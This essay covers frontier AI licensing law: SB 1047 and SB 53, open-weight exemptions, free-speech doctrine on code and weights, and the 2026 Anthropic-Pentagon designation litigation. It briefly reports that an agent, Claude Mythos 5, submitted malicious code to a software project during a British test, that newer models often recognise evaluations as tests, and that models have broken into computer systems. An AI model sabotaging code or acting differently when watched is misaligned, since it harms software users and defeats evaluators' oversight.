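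The test also has a flaw that better experiments wouldn't fix. Each release becomes part of the baseline for the next. In the example above, the second model raises the chance of an attack from 1.1% to 1.2%, which again looks negligible. After ten such releases the chance has doubled to 2%, so anyone using the test also needs to track the total increase.

CDT called the case for "rogue" AI speculative and short on specific evidence, but said that these concerns should not be dismissed out of hand, because even a very unlikely catastrophe could be enormous. EFF had been more categorical in 2023, when it wrote that there was "no inherent danger to open source AI". That is hard to reconcile with CDT's concession that there is "no way to rescind the publication of an open model". Openness doesn't necessarily make a general-purpose model dangerous, but it makes the danger from a dangerous model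 harder to contain.

NTIA largely agreed with CDT about what to do. Its *Policy Approaches and Recommendations* compared three options: restricting open weights, monitoring them while building the ability to respond, and accepting or promoting openness. It recommended the second, under which the government would not restrict the wide availability of weights "at this time" but would collect and evaluate evidence and keep the option of restricting some classes of model later. NTIA (2024) limited this advice to currently available systems when it announced the report on 30 July, and it acknowledged that the report offered relatively little insight into future releases.

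So NTIA didn't endorse openness permanently. Its plan also depends on officials noticing a danger in time. Once they have evidence that a model is dangerous, they can restrict later models, but people will already have copies of that model.

### California's SB 1047

California came closest to putting these arguments into law. State senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024, and both houses passed it that August. The final text, California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), covered a model if its training took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million. Someone who fine-tuned a covered model became responsible for the result only if they used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and spent more than $10 million. In June the Assembly committee had estimated that 10^26 operations was roughly ten times the computing used to train any existing model, so the bill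 covered no models that existed then.

Before training a covered model, a developer had to:

- protect it against theft and misuse;
- write a safety protocol, publish a redacted copy and say when it would shut the model down;
- be able to carry out that shutdown promptly.

Before release, the developer had to assess whether the model could cause or materially enable a "critical harm", such as a chemical or biological attack with mass casualties or a cyberattack on infrastructure that did at least $500 million of damage. It had to take reasonable care to prevent such harm, and could not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of it. From 2026, an independent auditor would check compliance every year.

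Several provisions addressed the objections from open-source developers. The shutdown duty applied only to copies that the developer controlled, so developers did not need a way to shut down copies that other people had downloaded. The bill also excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere. This exclusion was a version of the marginal risk test, but it covered only harm from information and not, for example, harm from a model that carried out an attack itself.

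SB 1047 wasn't a licensing bill, because no official had to approve anything. The developer had to send the Attorney General a signed statement of compliance within 30 days after the model's first release, but could keep the model on the market without a reply. The state could sue over violations. A first violation that caused harm or an imminent threat carried a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the computing used to train the model, and later ones carried up to 30%. The bill was closer to the law on negligent manufacturers than to the approval process for new drugs.

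An earlier draft, which the Assembly committee considered in June, came closer to licensing. From 2028, it would have required developers to obtain a certificate from a state-accredited auditor before releasing a covered model. The committee maintained that the bill did not create "a state-sponsored licensing regime", which was true in the sense that the auditors would be private. But developers could not have released a covered model without the certificate, even if the auditor never responded. The final bill required annual audits but no such certificate.

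### What EFF and Mozilla wanted changed

EFF's initial position was "support if amended". In its letter of 26 March 2024 to the chair of the state senate's Judiciary Committee, EFF (2024) asked legislators to refocus the bill on CalCompute, a proposed public computing cluster that would let people outside the large companies develop AI. EFF wanted the state to fund CalCompute fully and keep it independent of the companies it would compete with. The amendment would have kept the part of the bill that helped small developers and dropped most of the safety rules for large ones.

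The letter contains a better argument about entry costs than the 2023 framework does. EFF thought the bill was so unclear that very few people would understand how to comply, and that only the richest corporations would be able to operate. Vague rules are a different kind of burden from a $2 million fee, because a company can't budget for them. It can only hire more lawyers, or stay out. Legislators met some of EFF's specific complaints and left others alone:

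| EFF's complaint in March | The bill as passed in August |
|---|---|
| No definition of "unsafe behavior" or a "sustained sequence" of it | Both phrases gone |
| An open-ended category of threats of "comparable severity" | Still there |
| Criminal penalties for developers whose safety predictions proved wrong | Civil penalties |
| Data centres must identify customers and keep records for seven years | Still there, for customers using enough computing to train a covered model |
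| Data centres must be able to shut down customers' models | Still there |

*California Governor vetoes AI safety bill* (Bustamante, 2024) reports that the amendments of 15 August removed the penalty for perjury. They also dropped a proposed Frontier Model Division that would have overseen developers.

They weren't enough for EFF, which said in its review of the year's legislation that October that it had opposed SB 1047, and listed the bill's defeat among its victories. It still supported CalCompute, but objected to confusing rules, a focus on speculative catastrophes and a "shaky self-certification mechanism". The last complaint is hard to reconcile with the others, because if developers can't be trusted to certify their own models, someone else has to check them, which leads towards audits or licences. The final bill did require annual independent audits, though not before a release.

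Mozilla, EleutherAI, and Hugging Face (2024) wrote to Wiener on 8 August, a week before the amendments. Mozilla makes the Firefox browser, EleutherAI is a research group that publishes open models, and Hugging Face hosts them, so all three had a direct interest in the outcome. They praised CalCompute, as EFF had, but also called themselves strong proponents of effective AI regulation and asked for a better safety bill.

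They mainly argued that responsibility should fall on whoever can prevent the harm. The developer of a word processor can't promise that nobody will use it to write a ransom note. The analogy works for ordinary misuse, but the bill addressed mass casualties and huge financial losses, and a word processor doesn't give a kidnapper the skills to carry out a kidnapping. If a model gave someone a skill they lacked, its developer would have contributed much more to the crime.

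The three organisations also asked for a clearer definition of the "reasonable assurance" that developers had to give. The final bill instead required "reasonable care", a standard that courts already apply in negligence cases. The organisations' warning that start-ups and universities would soon exceed the computing threshold was less convincing, because a model also had to cost more than $100 million. The state agency could change the computing threshold, but only the legislature could change the dollar amount, apart from adjustments for inflation.

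### The veto and SB 53

Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. He objected that the bill applied stringent standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large model, regardless of whether the system was used in a high-risk setting or for critical decisions (Office of Governor Newsom, *Governor Newsom announces new initiatives to advance safe and responsible AI*, 2024). His objection is close to EFF's principle of regulating uses rather than the technology. That principle works better for hiring software than for weapons, because a model used for customer service might also be able to help someone make a pathogen.

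Newsom signed a milder law, SB 53, a year after vetoing SB 1047. It requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and transparency reports, and to tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about critical safety incidents, according to the California Legislature. It does not require anyone to get permission before releasing a model. SB 53 also set up a group to design CalCompute, the part of SB 1047 that EFF liked.

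Legislators did a lot to protect smaller companies. They raised the revenue at which a company counts as a large frontier developer from $100 million to $500 million, according to *SB 53*, a September 2025 analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. A start-up that spent $100 million of its investors' money on one model but had few customers would stay outside that category, although SB 1047 would have covered it.

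This largely refutes the claim that any rule for frontier models must severely harm small developers. But to satisfy opponents, legislators also dropped a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030. Disclosure is cheap partly because it doesn't include the expensive work of checking whether the disclosures are true.

### A release that nobody can undo

Supporters of licensing can accept nearly everything CDT said about the benefits of open models and still want officials to examine the most capable ones before publication, because the first clear sign of danger may come after the weights are public and can no longer be recalled.

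As an invented example, suppose a model has a 1% chance of proving dangerous, and a review before release would catch half of such cases. A dangerous closed model would do $5 billion of damage before the company withdrew it, while a dangerous open model would do $50 billion. The expected saving from the review is 0.01 × 0.5 × $5 billion, or $25 million, for the closed model, and $250 million for the open one. If the review takes three months and each month of delay costs the public $100 million in lost benefits, the delay costs $300 million, which is more than the review saves for either model. If the chance of danger is 2%, the review saves $500 million for the open model, which justifies the delay, but only $50 million for the closed one, which does not.

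Caution about open weights is more valuable because nobody can undo a release, but this does not prove that a licence does more good than harm. In this example, the answer depends on whether the risk is 1% or 2%, and nobody can measure it that precisely. The example also assumes that refusing a licence keeps the capability out of circulation. If a developer in another country publishes an equally capable model two months later, the refusal delays the capability's spread by only two months.

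This seems to me the best argument for licensing, and EFF's 2023 framework does not answer it. CDT's answer, that the government should first demand evidence of marginal risk, was persuasive for the models of early 2024. It gets weaker as models become more capable, since waiting for evidence is riskier when the evidence comes from a model that can't be recalled.

### The 2026 exemption for open models

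The United States applied its first release controls to closed models. On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed an export licence before giving any foreign person access to Claude Mythos 5 or Fable 5, even inside the United States. Anthropic couldn't check every user's nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone (Khawam, 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*). On 4 June, Guariglia had asked Congress to protect companies' right to release models without permission.

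An executive order that June also provided for government access to certain models in the 30 days before release. On 4 August the White House showed AI companies its framework for these reviews. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) and other reports say the framework exempted American open-weight models and described the review of closed ones as voluntary. Only closed American models with "state-of-the-art" hacking abilities would go to the government for testing. Xinhua, citing American media, reported that these would very probably include models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

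The burden fell on some of the largest developers and not on the open models that smaller companies build on, which is almost the reverse of what EFF predicted in 2023. This shows that a government can control frontier releases without closing off open models, at least for a time.

However, the exemption is hard to defend as a safety policy. Anthropic's shutdown in June was possible only because the company had kept the weights. The administration had therefore required review for models that a company could withdraw, while exempting open models, which nobody could withdraw. The best defence is that open models were less capable and so added little risk, which would make the exemption an application of the marginal risk test. In that case, the exemption should end when an open model catches up, and Xinhua reported that open models might face review later if their abilities improved sharply.

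Open developers can't easily plan for that possibility. *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* (Hess, 2026) reports that the White House had no plans to publish the framework, and companies could reasonably disagree with officials about what counts as state of the art. EFF had complained in 2024 that vague rules favour the companies with the most money. An unpublished rule is worse for a small developer, which may not have been at the meeting where the White House explained it. The EU's AI Act at least makes its partial exemptions for open-source models public.

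By the autumn, American legal writers were discussing how controls on open weights might work. Khawam argued that export controls could still reduce the risk, but only if applied at the right points. Requiring a licence to publish weights would also raise the question of whether weights are speech. Vagle (2026) considers that question unsettled in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*.

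## The objection that licensing restrains speech

If a model's weights count as speech, an agency that can forbid their publication has the power to censor, and American courts review censorship more strictly than almost any other regulation. A court could therefore strike down a licensing law even if the law cost little to obey and exempted small developers. The argument depends on the First Amendment, so it applies only in the United States. It dates back to EFF's challenge to export controls on encryption.

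### Where "code is speech" came from

In the early 1990s the US government classed encryption software as a munition. Daniel Bernstein, then a doctoral student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program called Snuffle and a paper explaining it. According to EFF, he had to register as an arms dealer and apply for an export licence to put them online, and officials warned him they would refuse the licence. EFF sued on his behalf in February 1995.

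In April 1996 Judge Marilyn Hall Patel found "no meaningful difference" between a programming language and German or French. She later held that the licence requirement was an unconstitutional prior restraint. In May 1999 a federal appeals court, the Ninth Circuit, agreed by two votes to one.

The appeal ruling was narrower than the slogan "code is speech" suggests. The majority held that source code, which programmers write and people can read, was expressive as cryptographers used it, because it let them state ideas precisely and check each other's work. The majority expressed no opinion on object code, which other software produces from source code for the computer to run. The dissenting judge saw even source code as a tool whose ultimate purpose was to encrypt messages.

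The Ninth Circuit then agreed to rehear the case before a larger panel and withdrew the 1999 opinion, but the government loosened its export rules and the rehearing never took place. Bernstein challenged the new rules too, but in October 2003 a judge dismissed that challenge and told him to come back if the government made a "concrete threat".

The appeal ruling therefore has no legal force, although other courts still cite it, as University of Minnesota law professor Rozenshtein points out in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights* (2024). Rozenshtein thinks the ruling stands only for the idea that something can be code and still be speech.

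Two later rulings survived. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a law professor represented by the ACLU of Ohio wanted to post encryption code on his website to show how computers work. The Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects source code, which it compared to a musical score that most people can't read. But because code also makes computers do things, the court called for intermediate scrutiny, a test that a law passes if it substantially serves an important government interest, and left a lower court to apply it.

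In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), the Second Circuit accepted that source code and object code can be speech between programmers. But it upheld an order against posting a program that decrypted DVDs, because the law targeted that function and not any idea the program expressed.

The Third Circuit's *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey* (2026) offers developers less support. The case concerns a New Jersey law that forbids sending computer files for 3D-printing guns to residents who aren't licensed or registered gun manufacturers. Defense Distributed argued that all code is protected. The court said that purely functional code isn't covered, and that whoever claims protection must show that the use in question communicates ideas. It said judges should consider who is communicating with whom, what the code is for and what, if anything, it conveys. The company lost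 because its complaint included too little information about the files.

Defense Distributed (2026) argues in its petition to the Supreme Court that the appeals courts now disagree about when the First Amendment covers code. New Jersey filed its opposition on 25 November, according to the docket (*Defense Distributed, et al., Petitioners v. Jennifer Davenport*, 2026), so the justices may yet settle the question.

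### Prior restraint and the Maryland film censors

A prior restraint is a government ban on expression before it is published. Courts distrust it more than punishment after publication, because the public never sees what the censor blocked and so can't judge whether the censor was right.

Mark and Scher distinguish two forms of prior restraint. The classic form is an outright order not to publish. The government failed to get one against the *New York Times* in the Pentagon Papers case of 1971, where Justice Potter Stewart wrote that publication would have to cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable damage" to justify such an order. In 1979 a judge did stop *The Progressive* magazine from printing an article about the hydrogen bomb, but the government dropped the case after another newspaper published similar material.

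An administrative prior restraint is a rule that people must get an official's permission before they speak. A licence to publish a model would take this form if publishing a model is speech. Such rules can be lawful, and the main case on how is *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965). Maryland required cinemas to submit every film to a board of censors, and it convicted an exhibitor who had shown one without doing so. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction because the law lacked three safeguards:

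- Within a short, fixed period, the censor must either license the film or go to court to stop it.
- The court must decide promptly.
- The censor must prove that the Constitution doesn't protect the film.

"Short" means weeks rather than months. In 1971 the Supreme Court read a customs law on obscene imports as giving officials 14 days to start a court case and the court 60 days to decide it. Other rulings require clear standards for refusing a licence, so that officials can't turn down applicants because they dislike them.

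A permit system that ignores content, such as one for rallies in a park, needs clear standards but not the *Freedman* procedures. In Mark and Scher's example, a ban on showing cannabis in public service announcements depends on content, while a ban on all such announcements after 10 p.m. doesn't. Content-based laws normally face strict scrutiny, under which the government must show that the law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest, and it usually loses. Content-neutral laws face intermediate scrutiny, and laws that don't restrict speech face hardly any First Amendment review.

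### Training a model

A training run is mostly arithmetic in a data centre. A licence required for every run above 10^26 operations wouldn't depend on the content of the model's output, so a court would probably apply intermediate scrutiny at most.

Mark and Scher think the First Amendment probably protects training algorithms, which engineers write in readable languages and discuss with each other. But a licence for a training run would leave engineers free to publish the algorithms. If the government also classified research papers on training methods, that would be a classic prior restraint and much harder to defend.

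In *AI + 1A*, written for the think tank TechFreedom, Barthold (2026) argues that choosing training data and setting a model's objectives are editorial decisions, like a newspaper's. A limit on computation wouldn't interfere much with those decisions. A board like Salvador's would inspect the training data in advance, and the argument would be stronger against such a board if it could refuse a licence because of the opinions in the data.

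Some opponents of release controls want to go further. thezvi's *The Once And Future Fable #5* quotes the policy analyst Dean Ball, who wanted lawsuits to establish that creating, distributing and using frontier AI are all protected expression. He also wanted to move beyond "'code is speech' copium", dismissing the old slogan as false comfort.

The ACLU's past cases support both sides, so they don't settle what it would say about a frontier licence. Against Clearview, it argued that extracting a faceprint from a published photo is conduct, not speech. A government lawyer could borrow that argument to defend a training licence, because training a language model also extracts patterns from material that other people published. But the ACLU was arguing about people's faces, and its Ohio affiliate argued for broad protection of code in *Junger*.

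### Publishing the weights

Rozenshtein shows a few lines of source code for a toy model beside that model's weights. Anyone who knows a little Python can follow the code, but even an expert can't read the weights, and a real model has billions of them. Developers distribute weights so that machines can run them. Rozenshtein concludes that there is no general right to publish weights. Mark and Scher likewise compare weights to object code, but they still advise legislators to draft laws as if courts might treat models as protected speech.

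Rozenshtein was responding to a joint comment to NTIA, led by CDT and Mozilla, which warned that export controls on weights could "unconstitutionally hinder scientific dialogue". Abundance Institute's *Public Interest Comment* (2024) claimed more broadly that the First Amendment limits the government's power over the publication and use of open models.

The use of open weights in research is the best support for the CDT-Mozilla comment. The scientists who found covert racial bias in language models needed open weights for some of their tests. A laboratory that publishes weights so that another can check its findings is doing something close to what Bernstein's fellow cryptographers did with source code. *Corley* also supports the comment, because the court treated even object code as speech when programmers exchanged it.

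Rozenshtein replies with an analogy from the law professor Orin Kerr. Giving someone a padlock to take apart may be the best way to explain how it works, but that doesn't make the padlock speech, because by that logic everything would be speech about itself. Rozenshtein also argues that calling model weights scientific data doesn't make them speech, because people mainly use them to make a computer do something, not to describe the world.

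Kerr's analogy fits commercial releases better than research releases. Under the Third Circuit's test, a university that publishes a model alongside a paper on its flaws would have a stronger free-speech claim than a company that publishes the same file as a product. A court might therefore uphold a licensing law in general but exempt some researchers.

If courts do protect weights, *Junger* and *Corley* suggest intermediate scrutiny for a law aimed at what a model can do. Paradis (2024) argues instead for strict scrutiny in *Regulations Targeting Large Language Models Warrant Strict Scrutiny Under the First Amendment*, relying on *Moody v. NetChoice*, a 2024 Supreme Court case about social media.

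### Offering a model as a service

A customer who pays for access to a model receives text, pictures and code, not the weights, so it doesn't matter whether anyone can read the weights. Rozenshtein accepts that limiting the use of models may violate users' rights, just as the government couldn't ban the sale of a video game merely because its object code isn't speech.

A law that licensed only open weights could be easier to defend in court than one that also covered services such as chatbots, because the safety argument for licensing is strongest for open weights, while the speech objection may be strongest for services.

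Barthold argues that anything that forces an AI company to censor itself also censors its users, and cites older rulings in support. In *Smith v. California* (1959), the Supreme Court overturned a bookseller's conviction for stocking an obscene book, because sellers who were held responsible for every book would stock fewer, and the public would lose access to lawful ones. In *Thomas v. Collins* (1945), it struck down a Texas law that required union organisers to get a licence before soliciting workers.

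Governments can also cite a precedent, *Commodity Futures Trading Commission v. Vartuli* (2000), in which the Second Circuit upheld a registration requirement for sellers of trading software. As the Third Circuit explains the decision, a program's communication with its user may be speech if it engages the user's mind, but not if the user merely does what is needed to make the program work. Under that reasoning, a chatbot's explanation of the causes of a war is protected, while an agent that breaks into a server after a one-line instruction looks much more like a tool.

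A court would probably apply intermediate scrutiny to a service licence that depended on hacking ability, and strict scrutiny to one that depended on the views a chatbot expressed. In June 2026 EFF applied the argument that "code is speech" to the export controls on Anthropic's models, though it accepted that real cybersecurity risks might justify limited rules. In its brief in *Anthropic v. Department of War*, EFF makes a different First Amendment argument, about retaliation.

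### What the model writes

If the conditions of a licence told a developer what the model may not say, the agency would be regulating content directly.

Whether a chatbot's words are speech is in dispute. In *Intentionally Unintentional*, Atkinson, Hwang and Morrison (2025) argue that they aren't, because a language model predicts likely words without intending to communicate anything, and that without a speaker, users have at most a weak right to listen. They allow an exception where a developer directs the model to produce a particular output, and acknowledge that a licensing system might be a prior restraint if courts did protect models.

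Judge Anne Conway, a federal judge in Florida, expressed similar doubts in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025). A mother sued the company after her teenage son, who had been talking to one of its chatbots, died by suicide. Conway refused to dismiss the case on First Amendment grounds, writing that the defendants had not explained why "words strung together by an LLM" were speech. The parties later settled, so no appeals court reviewed the ruling. The decision came from a trial judge early in the case and does not bind other courts.

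Conway looked for a human "expressive choice" behind the chatbot's words, an idea from Justice Amy Coney Barrett's separate opinion in *Moody*. Barthold objects that the First Amendment protects Jackson Pollock's paintings even though he didn't know where every drop of paint would land. Barthold also argues that developers make choices when they select a model's data and guardrails. In *Moody*, most of the justices treated a social media company's selection of posts as protected editing, though Barthold concedes that the Court could have decided the case without saying so.

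The other argument is based on the reader's rights. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a rule that made Americans return a postcard before they could receive communist propaganda from abroad. The Court relied on the recipient's rights. Atkinson and colleagues could answer that people wrote the propaganda, so *Lamont* doesn't show that there can be a right to listen when nobody is speaking.

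Mark and Scher offer a more convincing middle position, that the First Amendment protects people who use a model to express themselves, whether or not the model has any rights. A government that made chatbots refuse to help draft petitions against it would be restricting its citizens' speech, whatever the model intended. This position gives much less protection to an agent acting alone, such as Claude Mythos 5, which was not expressing any user's opinion when it submitted malicious code to a software project during the British test.

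FIRE also treats AI as an expressive tool, like the printing press or the camera. In a statement at the start of 2025, it argued that laws against fraud, defamation and discrimination already cover most of the harm, and that the person who breaks the law should be liable rather than the maker of the tool. The statement doesn't mention licensing. Its reasoning works best when there is a culprit and a court can still remedy the harm, which may not be true of a biological attack.

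### One imagined statute

Suppose Congress required a licence to use more than 10^26 operations to train a model, and another to publish the model's weights or sell access to it. An agency could refuse a licence if the model was "contrary to the public interest". It would have no deadline for deciding, and the developer would have to prove that the model was safe. The agency could also list subjects that the model must not discuss.

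A court would probably consider the parts separately. The training licence has the best chance, because the threshold has nothing to do with content. The list of forbidden subjects has the worst. The release licence depends heavily on its details:

| Feature | Makes the law weaker in court | Makes it stronger |
|---|---|---|
| Ground for refusal | "Public interest" | A named ability, such as helping to make a pathogen, measured by a published test |
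| Time to decide | No limit | A fixed number of weeks |
| If the agency doesn't answer | The developer keeps waiting | The developer may release the model |
| Proof | The developer must show safety | The agency must show danger |
| Going to court | The developer sues after a refusal | The agency must sue, and the court decides quickly |
| Limits on outputs | A list of subjects | A narrow ban, for example on instructions for weapons |

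Supporters of licensing would give up little by accepting clear grounds and a narrow rule on outputs, but they would lose a great deal from the other changes. If a developer may release a model when the agency does not respond, the law only requires the developer to notify the agency and lets the agency ask a judge for an order. The agency would also have to prove that a new model was dangerous, when testing methods are too weak to show reliably that a model is safe.

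Mark and Scher don't fully resolve this conflict. They want companies to demonstrate safety before release, but they also list the government's burden of proof among the safeguards that make licensing lawful. They respond that safety tests are content-neutral because the tests look for dangerous conduct such as scheming, not disfavoured opinions. If so, *Freedman* might not apply. They admit that this argument could fail, since testing whether a model explains how to make a weapon requires examining what it writes.

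The law might survive strict scrutiny. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the Supreme Court let the government forbid Americans to teach conflict resolution to designated terrorist groups, without proof that the groups were about to attack the United States. Mark and Scher think a ban on helping people make biological weapons could survive for similar reasons, but they think some courts may find loss of control over AI too abstract.

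Even intermediate scrutiny requires evidence. Atkinson and colleagues quote a 1994 ruling that the government must show that the harms are "real, not merely conjectural", and that its rule would actually reduce them. The government would therefore have to prove risks that are now disputed as speculative. It could point to documented cases of models breaking into computer systems, but it has no comparable record for pathogens. A law that required review of closed models but exempted equally capable open ones would also be vulnerable to challenge, because a judge could doubt that it reduced the danger.

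### Disclosure laws have a speech problem too

A legislature can avoid a prior restraint by requiring disclosure instead, but the First Amendment also limits laws that compel companies to speak. California's A.B. 2013 requires developers to post a summary of their training data, including its general sources, its approximate size, and whether it contains copyrighted or personal material. Elon Musk's company xAI challenged the law in court as it took effect at the start of 2026.

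*First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws* (Sokhansanj and Arnold, 2026) explains that the outcome may depend on which of three tests a court applies. Strict scrutiny is the default. Courts apply an intermediate test, from the case *Central Hudson*, to commercial speech such as advertising. The easiest test to meet, from *Zauderer*, allows compelled disclosures that are factual and uncontroversial, reasonably related to a substantial government interest and not unduly burdensome.

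On 4 March Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block the California law while the case continued. He treated the disclosures as commercial speech, because they help people compare models, but applied the *Central Hudson* test instead of the one that is easier for the state to meet. He warned that xAI had "a distinct possibility of prevailing on the merits". The law was still in force in June, while xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit.

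In 2024 the Ninth Circuit blocked a California law that made social media companies report on how they handled hate speech and misinformation. In another case, it blocked a requirement that companies report on the risks their online services pose to children, because they would have had to give opinions about what was harmful. Sokhansanj and Arnold advise legislators to ask for facts and to avoid forcing companies to adopt the government's view of a contested issue. FIRE raised a similar objection in 2025 to a Texas bill that would have made AI developers publish regular risk reports.

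California's SB 53 is harder to classify than the training-data law because whether a model could cause a catastrophe is a fiercely disputed judgement, not a fact like the size of a dataset. Courts have struck down compelled cancer warnings about the weedkiller glyphosate because scientists disagreed about the risk, and an AI company could make the same argument about catastrophic risk. SB 53's best defence is that it requires developers to publish their own safety frameworks in their own words. In the social media case, the Ninth Circuit suggested that a state may require a company to disclose its existing policies.

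## The objection that governments will abuse the power, tested in 2026

Officials could abuse a licensing law even if it survived every free-speech challenge. If they can refuse a release, they can use that power to punish a developer for criticising the president, or approve the release in exchange for a tool that searches Americans' messages. They could also hint that a company should change its chatbot's answers about an election before its next application. They would never need to put any of this in writing, because they could delay a release by asking for another round of tests.

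Most of this power comes from delay. As an invented example, suppose each month of waiting costs a developer $500 million and officials can hold up an application for three months before a court steps in. The developer would save money by making any concession that cost it less than $1.5 billion, even if it were certain to win in court. A right of appeal therefore protects the developer much less than it seems to, unless judges act within weeks.

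The United States came close to testing this objection in 2026, although Congress had passed no licensing law.

### The Pentagon's demand

The American military began using Anthropic's model Claude in 2024. In July 2025 the Pentagon, which now calls itself the Department of War, awarded the company an agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms let military users analyse foreign intelligence and carry out offensive hacking, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. According to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), these limits were purely contractual. Anthropic couldn't enforce them technically or see directly how the Pentagon used the model.

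In January 2026 the Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, ordered that every AI contract allow "any lawful use". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept the two on autonomous killing and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the Pentagon that Claude wasn't reliable enough for autonomous killing and that AI made possible new kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. EFF's Matthew Guariglia gave Congress a similar warning about surveillance that June.

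On 24 February Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would either designate it a "supply chain risk" and cut it off from government work, or invoke the Defense Production Act to declare it essential to national security and make it supply Claude without the limits. It is hard to see how both descriptions of the company could be true.

Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump called it a "radical left, woke company" and told every federal agency to stop using its products. About an hour later, Hegseth accused it of "arrogance and betrayal" and barred military contractors from doing any business with it. That order would have prevented a company that made army boots from using Claude to write its advertisements. The formal designation followed on 3 March, under two procurement laws.

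### Two lawsuits, two results

Anthropic sued on 9 March in a federal trial court in California and in the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington. The D.C. Circuit has exclusive authority to review designations under one of the two laws.

Civil liberties groups quickly sided with Anthropic. The docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* shows that EFF and FIRE filed a joint amicus brief in Washington on 12 March with the libertarian Cato Institute and two other organisations. Four days later, ACLU and CDT's *Unopposed Motion* (2026) asked the court to accept their brief as well. According to MLex's *ACLU says Anthropic has right to put guardrails on AI* (2026), the ACLU argued in April that AI makes extraordinarily intrusive surveillance possible when applied to bulk data, and that the government may not punish a company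 for warning about this. An organisation could make that argument whether it supported or opposed licensing frontier models.

Judge Rita Lin in California issued a preliminary injunction on 26 March. She wrote that if the Pentagon was worried about its chain of command, it "could just stop using Claude", Fortune (2026) reported. But on 8 April the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the designation it was reviewing. It weighed a contained financial risk to one company against having judges manage how the military gets AI during a war.

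Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on 27 August, and MeriTalk reports that she permanently blocked the designation. The government's whole written justification was a four-page memorandum by Under Secretary Emil Michael. By the time of the ruling, the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, so its case depended on its claim that it couldn't trust Anthropic, partly because the company had been "increasingly hostile" in the press. Yet on 4 March, the day after the formal designation, Michael had told Amodei in an email about their draft contract, "I think we are very close here". Lin concluded that the government had unlawfully retaliated against a critic.

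On 25 September the D.C. Circuit upheld the other designation by two votes to one. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) describes the majority's reasoning, which differs from Lin's on several points:

| | California, 27 August | Washington, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Section 3252, which dates from 2010 | The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
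| Risk it covers | An "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system | "Any person" may manipulate a product so as to deny its function, whatever the motive |
| Reason for the designation | Anthropic's criticism of the government | Anthropic's refusal of a contract term |
| Lack of advance notice | Violated due process | Harmless, since Anthropic could respond afterwards |
| Result | Anthropic won | The designation stands |

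The two courts were interpreting different statutes, and the D.C. Circuit said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's interpretation of the statute in her case. The penalties also differed, since Lin was judging Trump's ban and Hegseth's boycott as well as a designation. A contract dispute can't easily explain a boycott that covered work unrelated to the military. A plausible account is that Anthropic's refusal started the dispute and its public criticism made the punishment worse.

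Judge Karen Henderson, who dissented in Washington, thought Congress did not intend the 2018 law to cover a contractor that openly enforced its own restrictions. She warned that any company replacing Anthropic would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same label. Her warning is the second form of the abuse objection, that officials will use a security power to obtain a tool the developer doesn't want to provide.

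Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gave the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The petition was still pending on 20 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to grant it because in three major cases since 2018 the court reversed rulings that favoured the executive.

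### The Pentagon's side

Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said in February that the department had no interest in the uses Anthropic refused to support: mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, and autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement, WFMD reported. On this account, the dispute was about who decides how the military uses AI. Voters can remove a president who misuses the army, but they have no say over a software supplier.

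Michael was also worried because an Anthropic executive had asked a contractor about the use of Claude in a sensitive operation abroad. Media reports in the court record connected this to the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January. Michael wrote that the question raised doubts about whether the company would disable its software. Anthropic suggested there had been a misunderstanding, and Amodei had told the Pentagon before the designation that the company didn't object to that use.

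Lin found it undisputed that Anthropic can't access, alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon has deployed it. The D.C. Circuit majority replied that the military can't rely on systems "trapped in amber" and will need new versions, which Anthropic will train. The Pentagon tests each version before using it, but good results give limited assurance because newer Claude models often identify a situation as a possible test. These are serious reasons for caution, though they apply to every supplier of advanced models.

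Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, defends the Pentagon on behalf of the America First Policy Institute, a pro-Trump think tank. Thayer agrees that national security can't end judicial review, but thinks Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when an essential supplier reserves control over lawful military uses. That uncertainty would be a good reason for the Pentagon to buy from someone else, which Lin left it free to do, but it doesn't justify Hegseth's boycott.

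### Export controls and the models that followed

On 2 June Trump signed an executive order that set up voluntary government testing of frontier AI models before release. It stated that nothing in the relevant section authorised a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. Ten days later the Commerce Department imposed the export controls that led Anthropic to disable Mythos 5 and Fable 5 for everyone.

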